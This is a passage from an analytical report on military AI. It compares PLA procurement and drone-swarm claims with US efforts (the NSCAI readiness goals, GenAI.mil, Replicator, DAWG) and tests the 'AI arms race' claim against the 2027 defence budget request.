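The contracts were small too. The 2,090 awards with a published value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. In January 2024, for example, Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". The name suggests something like Maven, but the contract was worth only about $167,000.

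A total of 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Average value | Leading supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | Not counted here | About $747,000 | CETC (90) |
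| Research institutions | 423 | About $161,000 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92) |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | About $170,000 | iFlytek Digital (20), which works on speech recognition |

State-owned companies won an estimated 410 contracts, based on their total of $242.9 million and the share of their awards with no published value. Private companies thus won more contracts but much less money.

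Military-civil fusion therefore seems to have brought many new suppliers to the PLA. Kania had been unsure that it would. But the sample probably exaggerates their role, because the PLA publishes such notices partly to reach companies that have not worked with it before, and some firms that report no state ownership may have hidden ties to the state. The sample also omits classified purchases, which may well include the largest AI programmes.

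The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent.

The PLA has more recently taken an interest in Chinese language models. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. These few tenders may understate the PLA's use of such models, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without a contract. The Pentagon thinks language models could help the PLA write code for cyber operations, answer officers' questions and tailor propaganda. The PLA's progress on these uses is not public.

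Some PLA units also asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) treats requests like these as a reason to restrict exports.

### Swarms, drones and command software

China has shown many unmanned systems in public. A military parade in September 2025 focused on ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Swarms, in which drones share information and divide a task among themselves, have received particular attention since then.

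| System | What the public has seen | Highest stage the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm at a PLA institution | A test on state television in January 2026, with one soldier supervising about 200 drones | Funded |
| Atlas drone swarm | A full demonstration on state television in March 2026, with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle | Funded |
| L30 unmanned boats | An exercise off Zhuhai in March 2026 in which a group of boats patrolled and intercepted | Funded, possibly fielded |
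| GJ-11 stealth drone | Air force footage; a Chinese commentator puts its take-off weight at over 10 tonnes | Probably fielded |
| Air-defence software on the frigate *Qinzhou* | An official report that the navy is adding an algorithm to cover blind spots | Funded, possibly fielded |

Almost all of this comes from Chinese state media, which have no reason to show failures. For example, a soldier supervising 200 drones on a test range may face no jamming. Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026) covers the stealth drone's size and possible weapons, but these don't show how autonomous it is, since a large unmanned aircraft can still depend on a pilot on the ground.

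An institute of CETC, which makes swarm technology itself, wrote in September that China was moving from small demonstrations of drone swarms to "systematic deployment" (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). It warned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat, and proposed judging a swarm by whether it can survive, understand its surroundings and plan.

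Less is known about command software. CETC advertises a "joint command and control system", and one of its institutes won a $5.1 million contract for an information system based on big data. There is no good public evidence that ordinary Chinese headquarters rely on such software the way American ones rely on Maven, though the PLA would have good reasons to keep it secret if they did.

No Chinese system in the table has reached the "used in combat" stage. China has not fought a war for decades, so this is weak evidence of how good the systems are.

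### Obstacles that Chinese experts describe

Chinese specialists are often less confident about AI in warfare than Chinese television coverage is. CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on the subject and found specialists worried about data, testing, networks and whether commanders could trust the software. These problems make one another worse. For example, the PLA has few recordings of American submarines trying to hide in wartime, so it is hard to train software to find them and equally hard to test whether the software works, which gives officers little reason to trust it. Probasco and colleagues write that Chinese scholars also often doubt whether the PLA could keep its networks secure in a war, and without networks the software would have no data.

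Chips remain a weakness for China, as they were in 2017. The Pentagon found that in 2024 China was still behind the West in the most advanced AI chips, though Chinese companies had narrowed the gap in language models.

Centralised command also remains a problem. In November 2026 writers in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, argued that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). They pointed to Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the party will let junior officers make more decisions. Kania raised the same doubt nine years earlier, and it is more credible now that PLA Daily has published a version of it.

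PLA leaders hope AI will make up for weak or inexperienced officers. That could work for routine staff tasks, but an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, takes its title from Chinese officers' term for the effects of a long peace. Without recent wars of its own, the PLA tries to learn from other countries' wars. *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (The Star, 2026) describes the PLA's study of Ukraine as the most systematic by any outside power, but limited because China is not fighting there. Chinese engineers can copy a Ukrainian drone, but they don't get weekly reports from the front on how Russian forces have learned to stop it.

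Purges have also disrupted the PLA's leadership. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, probably because of corruption when he ran the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Kania had identified that department as a funder of military AI. Investigators suspended another member of the top military commission in November 2024, and researchers at CSIS have since counted more than 100 senior officers removed. The effect on AI is unclear. Frightened officials may put off large purchases, but DeepSeek tenders kept appearing through 2025 during the purge.

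### Whether China is behind or ahead

Analysts disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who describes China's official attitude to military AI as cautious. According to Yi, Chinese academics openly acknowledge that China "cannot currently close the overall gap" with the United States. On this view, the PLA is choosing a few areas where AI could help it most. Chinese academics have some incentive to stress the gap because it helps justify research funding, but they would gain little from inventing one.

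The same article cites a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may already have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. Ruzic argues that China can adopt military AI faster because it has a huge manufacturing base, a policy of using commercial technology and centrally set technical standards. He acknowledges that he inferred this from outside indicators because Chinese institutions are opaque.

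Ruzic also argues that Chinese planners mean to exploit the time Western forces spend on human review, citing two PLA Daily articles by Wang Ronghui from 2023 and 2025. The articles are about "dissipative warfare", which means wearing down an enemy's military, political and economic systems until they stop working properly. Two newspaper articles by one writer are weak evidence of a plan, especially when the same newspaper has published complaints that the PLA's own decisions are too slow.

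The two sides are partly talking about different things, since China can be behind in advanced chips and the best AI models and still be ahead in making cheap drones. Its strength in manufacturing is well established, and its limits on exports of drone parts have already caused problems for Ukraine. The evidence that it leads in swarm software is much weaker, because it comes from demonstrations that nobody outside China has been able to test. Kania's warning that China might take the lead has come true only in part, and more clearly in manufacturing than in AI.

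Even a clear American lead in AI models would not determine which military uses AI better. Probasco and colleagues caution that the Pentagon could have the best models available and still put AI into service more slowly than the PLA.

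## Two American deadlines: AI readiness by 2025 and the Replicator drones

American officials and their advisers have tried to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI by setting deadlines. In March 2021 a congressional commission called for an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

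### What "AI-ready" meant

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had 15 members from business, universities and the national security agencies. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset Strategy, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" by 2025. They considered China an equal in many areas of AI and took seriously its aim of leading the world within a decade. They wrote that the US government had run some exciting experiments but was a long way from ready. The business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated, because they knew that large organisations could adopt AI.

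*AI and Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, set out what readiness required. The press and research groups reported the spending figures.

- Skills: troops would have "baseline digital literacy".
- Shared data and software: troops would have what they needed for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations".
- Readiness goals: the Pentagon would set performance goals for AI and digital readiness by the end of 2021.
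- A joint network: by the same date, the Pentagon would define the architecture of a secure network, built on open standards, that all the services could use.
- Research money: AI research would rise to $8 billion a year by 2025, from about $1.5 billion, according to Marine Corps Times (2021). CRA (2021), an association of computing researchers, adds that science and technology as a whole would get at least 3.4 percent of the defence budget, up from 2.3 percent.

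Only the last three items had a date or an amount. The commissioners did not say how much digital literacy was enough, or how common AI had to be to count as "ubiquitous".

Parts of the armed forces already wanted the technology. Shortly before the final report came out, Work said that regional and functional commands had sent the Pentagon's Joint AI Center 130 requests for help, according to Federal News Network.

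### What auditors found

The best evidence on readiness comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and from the Pentagon's inspector general. Auditors look for faults and write more about missing plans than about working software, so their findings probably make the Pentagon look less ready than it was.

The Pentagon was almost two years late with its readiness goals. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that the department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the money or risks involved, and that its inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. The Pentagon published goals and outcomes for AI in November 2023 but left the performance indicators for later.

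The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon had formed from four older bodies, was responsible for writing those indicators. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy and the directive setting out the office's role were both still drafts in June 2024. The directive had been due two years earlier. Officials told the inspectors that the lack of a policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The office got its charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 it still had not published the directive defining everyone else's role.

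Witnesses disagree most about the joint network, which the Pentagon began in 2019 and now calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The network is supposed to pass data between systems automatically, whereas at present an analyst may have to read data from one system and type it into another. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) described the project as in its "early stages", with only broad goals, more than a year after the commission's deadline for an architecture. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon has not yet defined capabilities needed to achieve JADC2, GAO says* reports that the Pentagon also had no overall estimate of the cost or schedule.

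Two years later, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) criticized the effort more bluntly. It found that the services were still working largely in isolation, which would deliver the network slowly and inefficiently, "if at all". Officials classified so much data that it was hard to share, and the people GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on that problem. Even Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, lacked guidance on which projects to prioritize, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open.

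*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), by two former Pentagon officials, gives a much more favourable account of the network. It reports that the network reached a "minimum viable capability" in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. Radha Iyengar Plumb used to run the AI office, so she is defending her own work. But the two accounts are compatible, because Plumb and Horowitz were describing whether commanders had useful tools, while GAO was examining whether the services were building towards a common design. The commission had asked for a common design, which the Pentagon did not produce on time.

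GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who its AI specialists were or which jobs needed them. The Pentagon later estimated that it would fix this by the end of March 2027, more than a year after the commission's deadline, and said it needed more money to do it. The commission also wanted everyone else to have basic AI skills, and the number of people using AI is a rough guide to those. James Mazol, a senior research official, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began in January 2025 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That was under 3 percent of a workforce of 3 million.

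The Pentagon made more progress on sharing data. By May 2025 it had connected 437 systems to Advana, its department-wide data store, which held about 65.7 petabytes. It had less success with the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon's AI office merged parts of the platform into Advana and dropped the rest, telling GAO that users had adopted other tools.

Connecting a system to Advana did not guarantee that its data were reliable. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined the 387 connected systems that don't handle finance and found that the AI office had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of them. The office did not check that data had arrived complete and accurate, and it did not automatically warn a system's owners when a transfer failed. It therefore had little basis for assuming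 the data were right, although the audit did not show that they were wrong. Aides to senior leaders could also name only a few cases in which those leaders routinely used Advana's non-financial data.

Officials replied that they were short of staff and had not thought the federal security standard applied to every system. They agreed to two of the auditors' 12 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the office plans to rely less on data-sharing agreements over the next two years.

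The Pentagon is now reorganising Advana. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) divides the work among three programmes, including one for finance. The Department has since announced that outside examiners gave the new War Data Platform a clean opinion. The examiners checked financial reporting, which the inspector general had deliberately left out, so the opinion doesn't show whether the other data are reliable.

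Research funding also fell short. The Pentagon's fiscal 2025 budget request included about $1.8 billion for AI, less than a quarter of what the commission wanted, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same programmes.

The Pentagon missed both deadlines at the end of 2021 and the spending goal, and it only partly met the goals for skills and shared data. Officials from both parties said the department was behind, though each side had a reason to blame the other. Plumb and Horowitz, who had served under President Biden, wrote in August 2025 that it was stuck in "experimentation mode". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, Trump's technology chief at the Pentagon, has said the department historically under-deployed AI.

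The United States used Maven against Iran less than two months after the end of 2025, which showed that a well-funded programme can be ready for combat even when the rest of the department is not.

### GenAI.mil and the "AI-first" strategy

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, three weeks before the commission's deadline year ended. The website gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, making them available to 3 million people, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

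Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June. But Mazol said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the site and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, so Constantin's "daily" was probably a mistake.

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been quoting an old number. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had published nearly the same one in early July, before ChatGPT arrived. Even on the lower figures, more than half the workforce had tried the site and about one person in six used it regularly. By the commission's standard of access to software, this was a large step forward, though most of it came just after the deadline.

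Much of the work on GenAI.mil is office work. Staff use it to draft reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). By April they had also built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had joined the tools for unclassified work. But Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

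A large number of users does not show that the armed forces operate differently. Suppose a supply officer uses Gemini on GenAI.mil to write a request for helicopter parts in ten minutes instead of an hour. The same people still have to approve it, and the parts arrive no sooner. GenAI.mil has gained a user, but no more helicopters can fly. To get more of them flying, the unit might let software predict which parts will wear out and order them in advance, and its commander would have to give up some of the approvals.

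According to Harper, more than 100,000 people used Maven in September 2026. That is about a seventeenth of the number who had tried GenAI.mil, but Maven has changed how headquarters find and process targets.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same distinction in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued on 9 January. He wrote that becoming "AI-first" "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows". Commanders would have to work out how they would design each process from scratch with today's AI, and then rebuild it that way. The strategy was one of three memos he issued that day, and he followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

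Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader and a first demonstration due within six months. GenAI.mil was one. Others included Agent Network, which would develop AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks, and Swarm Forge, in which elite units would test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. He also ordered:

- the AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release;
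- any part of the department that refused the AI office's request for data to justify itself within seven days;
- a monthly board to waive rules that slowed AI down, unless they were laws;
- each service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to lead AI integration within 30 days.

He accepted more risk in exchange for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

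These orders are specific, but most are about procedure, so a commander can comply by appointing an AI lead on time and still ignore that person's advice. Hegseth told the services to deliver catalogues of their data within 30 days, but the May 2021 memo he cited had already required such catalogues. The 30-day rule for new models looks hard to meet, since Tucker reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon added it. Later versions may get through faster now that the Pentagon has tested the product once.

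A shortage of computing power may limit the Pentagon's use of AI. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in September that people were putting AI into everything. "That scares me," he said, because neither the Pentagon nor the industry had enough computing capacity. He wanted the department to match the size of each model to the job.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. Plumb and Horowitz called this a demotion and predicted that it would add bureaucracy and signal to the armed forces that AI was still an experiment. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said the change had allowed the office "to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

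The growth of GenAI.mil, which opened four months after the move, supports Mapes's view. But Plumb and Horowitz were mainly concerned with purchasing and operations centres, and user numbers are weak evidence about either. In June 2026, the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check of what the Pentagon had done about the recommendations still open, including those from 2024.

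### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023 at a defense industry conference. China has more ships, missiles and troops near Taiwan than the United States, and Hicks wanted to offset them with drones cheap enough to lose, which the Pentagon calls "attritable". She promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, which put the final deadline in August 2025.

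The Pentagon named some of the systems it chose and kept others secret. In 2024 it picked the Switchblade 600, a flying munition that can destroy a tank. Later that year it added the Altius-600, which can scout or attack, two small reconnaissance drones called the Ghost-X and the C-100, and an experimental Air Force design for a cheap long-range weapon. It also wanted drone boats. A human operator chooses the Switchblade's target, so even if Replicator had fully succeeded, it would not have given the United States thousands of autonomous weapons as the Pentagon's directive defines them.

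Far fewer systems arrived than Hicks had promised. A Washington Times review from November 2025, cited by DroneXL, concluded that the programme seemed to have fielded "only hundreds, not thousands" by the deadline. The exact number is classified. Ukraine was producing several hundred drones every hour or two that year, but most of those were small and short-range, whereas a drone for a war over Taiwan may have to fly hundreds of kilometres across open sea.

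In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures in testing. Some systems were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build in the quantities Hicks wanted. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could control large numbers of drones from different manufacturers at once. Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California that summer, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it.

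The software problem matters most for forecasts about AI. Besides terminal guidance, drones in a swarm need to be able to avoid one another and carry on when some are lost or jammed. Manufacturers also have to agree on how their drones will exchange data.

Officials did not publicly explain the missed target. That November, the Pentagon said only that the whole Replicator portfolio had "transitioned" to a new group. Haye Kesteloo, who writes for DroneXL, blames the Pentagon's weapons-buying process and doubts that it knows how to buy drones in bulk without quality and compatibility problems. Two years was also very little time for a department whose major weapons can take 20 years to develop. Hicks left office in January 2025, seven months before the deadline, and her successors had less reason to rescue a Biden programme.

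### DAWG and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command, took over Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. In November 2025 the Pentagon named Marine Lieutenant General Francis Donovan its director. DAWG's staff test drones with commandos and concentrate on larger attack drones with enough range for a war in the Pacific.

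The Pentagon has requested more than 200 times as much money for this small office in 2027 as it received in 2026. But officials have described DAWG's purpose much more loosely than Hicks described Replicator's. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* quotes the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, who called the group a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works out how to integrate it. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, another budget official, said the plan was not to settle on one design and "procure it forever".

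This is sensible because a warehouse full of one model might be useless within a year if an enemy found a counter to it. But the plan also leaves DAWG with no published target for how many drones to deliver by a particular date. A separate Pentagon programme for smaller drones, Drone Dominance, is supposed to buy 200,000 by 2027.

The Pentagon has kept reassigning responsibility for drones. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico.

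*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes Hegseth's proposal. The command would have "service-like authorities", which suggests it could buy equipment and train people as the Army and Navy do. A four-star officer would lead it. Each service would create new job categories so that troops could make a career in autonomous systems. Hegseth argued that no single type of drone wins wars, and that Ukraine had succeeded by building a system that could adapt.

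A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation. The team is supposed to put drone operators in direct contact with companies and move money and decisions closer to frontline units. One of its two leaders is Owen West, who also directs the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that lost responsibility for Replicator a year earlier.

Congress still has to pass legislation for the command, and Hegseth's target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027.

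### A broad goal and a narrow one

Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the Pentagon was "AI-ready". The commission had closed in October 2021, and auditors examined only parts of its list. At the end of 2025, a loyal official could have cited Advana and GenAI.mil to claim success, and a critic could have pointed to the joint network to dispute it. The deadline passed with little notice, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth replaced the goal with "AI-first", which has no deadline.

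It was much easier to judge whether Replicator had met its target. The programme delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands, so outsiders could tell it had fallen short even though the exact number was secret. Within months, the failure led the Pentagon to move the programme to a new organisation with a different way of working.

Narrow targets also have a weakness, because they can be met without serving their purpose. The Pentagon could have met Hicks's deadline and announced a success by buying 2,000 cheap quadcopters that would have been useless in the Pacific and would not have improved its chances of defending Taiwan. The commission's vague goal was closer to what matters, which is whether AI changes how the whole department works.

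The date for the Autonomous Warfare Command is easy to check, but the Pentagon could meet it just by appointing a general and opening a headquarters. A more useful test in October 2027 would be how many ordinary combat units have autonomous drones and train with them regularly.

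## Is there an arms race? The spending test

Hegseth's plans for drones and AI depend on money that Congress has mostly not provided. Budgets also help test one of the forecasts, the 2015 open letter's warning of a "global AI arms race". American officials have used similar language since. If such a race is under way, military spending should be growing unusually fast in more than one country.

### Scharre's case against the label

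Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS looked for that growth in 2021 and did not find it. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace had published in 1979. Wallace set these conditions for an arms race:

- Two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- Their rivalry causes the increase, rather than domestic pressures.
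- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most also look for unusually rapid growth. The standard examples of arms races are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

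Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, but that their spending on AI was far too low to count as an arms race. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon had about $5 billion for AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion.

This comparison is loose because Wallace's thresholds are growth rates and 0.7 percent is a share of the budget. AI spending could have been doubling every year and still have made up only 0.7 percent of the budget in 2020. But the small share does support Scharre's conclusion. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending the following year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent, so AI alone could not have produced the kind of growth Wallace described.

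The $5 billion figure was also uncertain. Around the same time, the National Security Commission on AI used a figure of about $1.5 billion for AI research, though either number leads to the same conclusion.

Scharre also objected to the word "arms". He compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armed forces use but which are not weapons. Companies were spending far more on AI than the Pentagon was, and most of that money had nothing to do with weapons.

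### Why he preferred "security dilemma"

Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous. He preferred the term security dilemma because states can make each other less safe without spending abnormal amounts. One of his examples is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, and both sides suffered more without gaining much military advantage.

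He worried that a military might skip tests of an AI system to field it before a rival fields its own. His evidence that militaries skip tests comes from the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign competitor, so the example shows that haste is dangerous but doesn't show that rivalry causes haste.

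A state in a security dilemma can still have good reason to build a new weapon. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who points out that making a rival less secure can be worthwhile if it deters an attack. This becomes a problem if the rival responds and both states end up worse off.

### The request for 2027

Scharre wrote that spending was too low "at least at present", so his conclusion needs checking against later budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion in mandatory funding and $1.0 billion in discretionary funding for DAWG, the office that took over Replicator. The Pentagon also requested $29.5 billion in mandatory funding for an "AI arsenal", which DefenseScoop describes as supercomputers and secure data centres. Together these make up $84.1 billion of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion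 request, or 5.8 percent, about eight times the share that Scharre found for 2020.

That percentage depends heavily on what counts as AI. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack). Much of the money would therefore buy airframes, engines and transport. The AI in a drone can be a very small part of its cost, as with Ukraine's $50 guidance modules.

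Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) counts differently and gives $58.5 billion for AI. That total includes $46 billion for the arsenal, probably because it covers several years, but it can include very little of DAWG's money.

| What counts as military AI | Amount requested | Share of $1.45 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG's discretionary money only | $1.0 billion | 0.07 percent |
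| The AI arsenal only | $29.5 billion | 2.0 percent |
| Washington Technology's count, partly multi-year | $58.5 billion | 4.0 percent |
| DAWG and the AI arsenal | $84.1 billion | 5.8 percent |
| Washington Technology's count plus DAWG | About $113 billion | 7.8 percent |

None of these items matches what Bloomberg Government counted in 2020. The closest may be the $2.2 billion that Washington Technology lists for research on AI techniques, which is less than half of Bloomberg's $5 billion. The two figures cover different things, so they don't show that AI research has shrunk, but the eightfold rise can't be taken literally either.

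DAWG's own growth figure is also misleading. Its budget would rise more than 24,000 percent from the $225.9 million it received in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. But the Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, nearly all of it outside DAWG. The new request is about four times that amount, which is still very fast growth for a single year.

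Wallace's test applies to the whole military budget, and the request easily passes it, at $440.9 billion, or 44 percent, above the amount for 2026. AI would account for a minority of the increase. If the arsenal is entirely new, DAWG and the arsenal together would add about $84 billion, or 19 percent of the increase. On their own, they would raise the 2026 budget by about 8 percent. Without them, it would still grow by about 35 percent, mostly for things such as ships, missiles and aircraft.

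### Mandatory and discretionary money

All of these calculations count requested money as spending, though Congress has to approve it first. Congress approves discretionary money each year in appropriations acts. Mandatory money comes from other laws, such as those that set up Social Security, which the government pays automatically to anyone who qualifies.

The Pentagon used "mandatory" for money that Congress might add through reconciliation, Cushman explains in *Pentagon budget 2027*, so none of the mandatory request is automatic. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, so the party in control needs no votes from the other side. Hurst said the Pentagon had put items in the mandatory request that were "kind of a one-time plus up", and that it wanted more freedom over when to commit the money.

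The Pentagon requested $350 billion through the reconciliation bill, including 98 percent of the money for DAWG and all of the money for the arsenal. If that bill fails and Congress approves the rest of the request, the military budget will be about $1.1 trillion. That 9 percent increase over 2026 is just under Wallace's threshold, even before adjusting for inflation.

The 2026 total included more than $100 billion in one-time money from an earlier reconciliation law. If that money is excluded, the regular budget would grow by more than 20 percent. But part of this growth would replace the one-time money, so the 9 percent figure is a better measure of how much more the Pentagon would have.

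Money from reconciliation also reaches contractors slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year after Congress passed the earlier law, the government had committed only half of the funds. Wallace's definition is based on what states actually spend, so even a full $350 billion would take several years to count toward it.

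### What Congress did with the request

The committees gave DAWG the small discretionary amount and left the rest to reconciliation. In July 2026 the House passed a defence authorisation bill with $1.0 billion for DAWG, and the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee supported the same amount. The Congressional Research Service lists nothing for the AI arsenal in any of the three bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to hold back some of DAWG's funds, along with some of Hegseth's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

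Senate appropriators disliked the Pentagon's reliance on one-time money, arguing that companies won't build factories without steady orders. They moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion" for DAWG, spread across the armed services. This may or may not include the $1.0 billion already requested, so the Senate figure is either $3 billion or $4 billion, between 5 and 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

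The same senators set aside $40.6 billion for new multi-year contracts for missiles and interceptors, at least ten times what they gave DAWG. Their bill's total almost exactly matched the Pentagon's regular budget request, so they had to find the money elsewhere, partly by spreading the cost of several ships over more years. They put munitions well ahead of autonomy, which is understandable after a war that used up so many interceptors.

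Few people in Congress seem confident about the $350 billion bill. In June, two senior Republican appropriators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, doubted that the Senate would pass it. In July, House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defence (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*), and the House approved the budget resolution by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections. In mid-October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

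Republicans then lost the elections, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. On 12 November, President Trump urged the Senate to pass the bill before then. Six days later John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. House Republicans told Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, that the bill had no chance of passing without spending cuts to pay for it. The House had 16 working days left. Thune had not ruled out reconciliation but wanted to explore a deal with Democrats. The Democrat who will probably chair the House Armed Services Committee has talked of capping the defence budget at $1 trillion, according to McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*.

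DAWG might still get much more than the committees offered. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to protect its drone spending if the bill failed. Congress would have to approve any large change. Replacing fighter jets with drones in a flat budget would also be modernisation rather than an arms race under Wallace's definition, even if the Pentagon did it because of China.

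### Chinese and Russian spending

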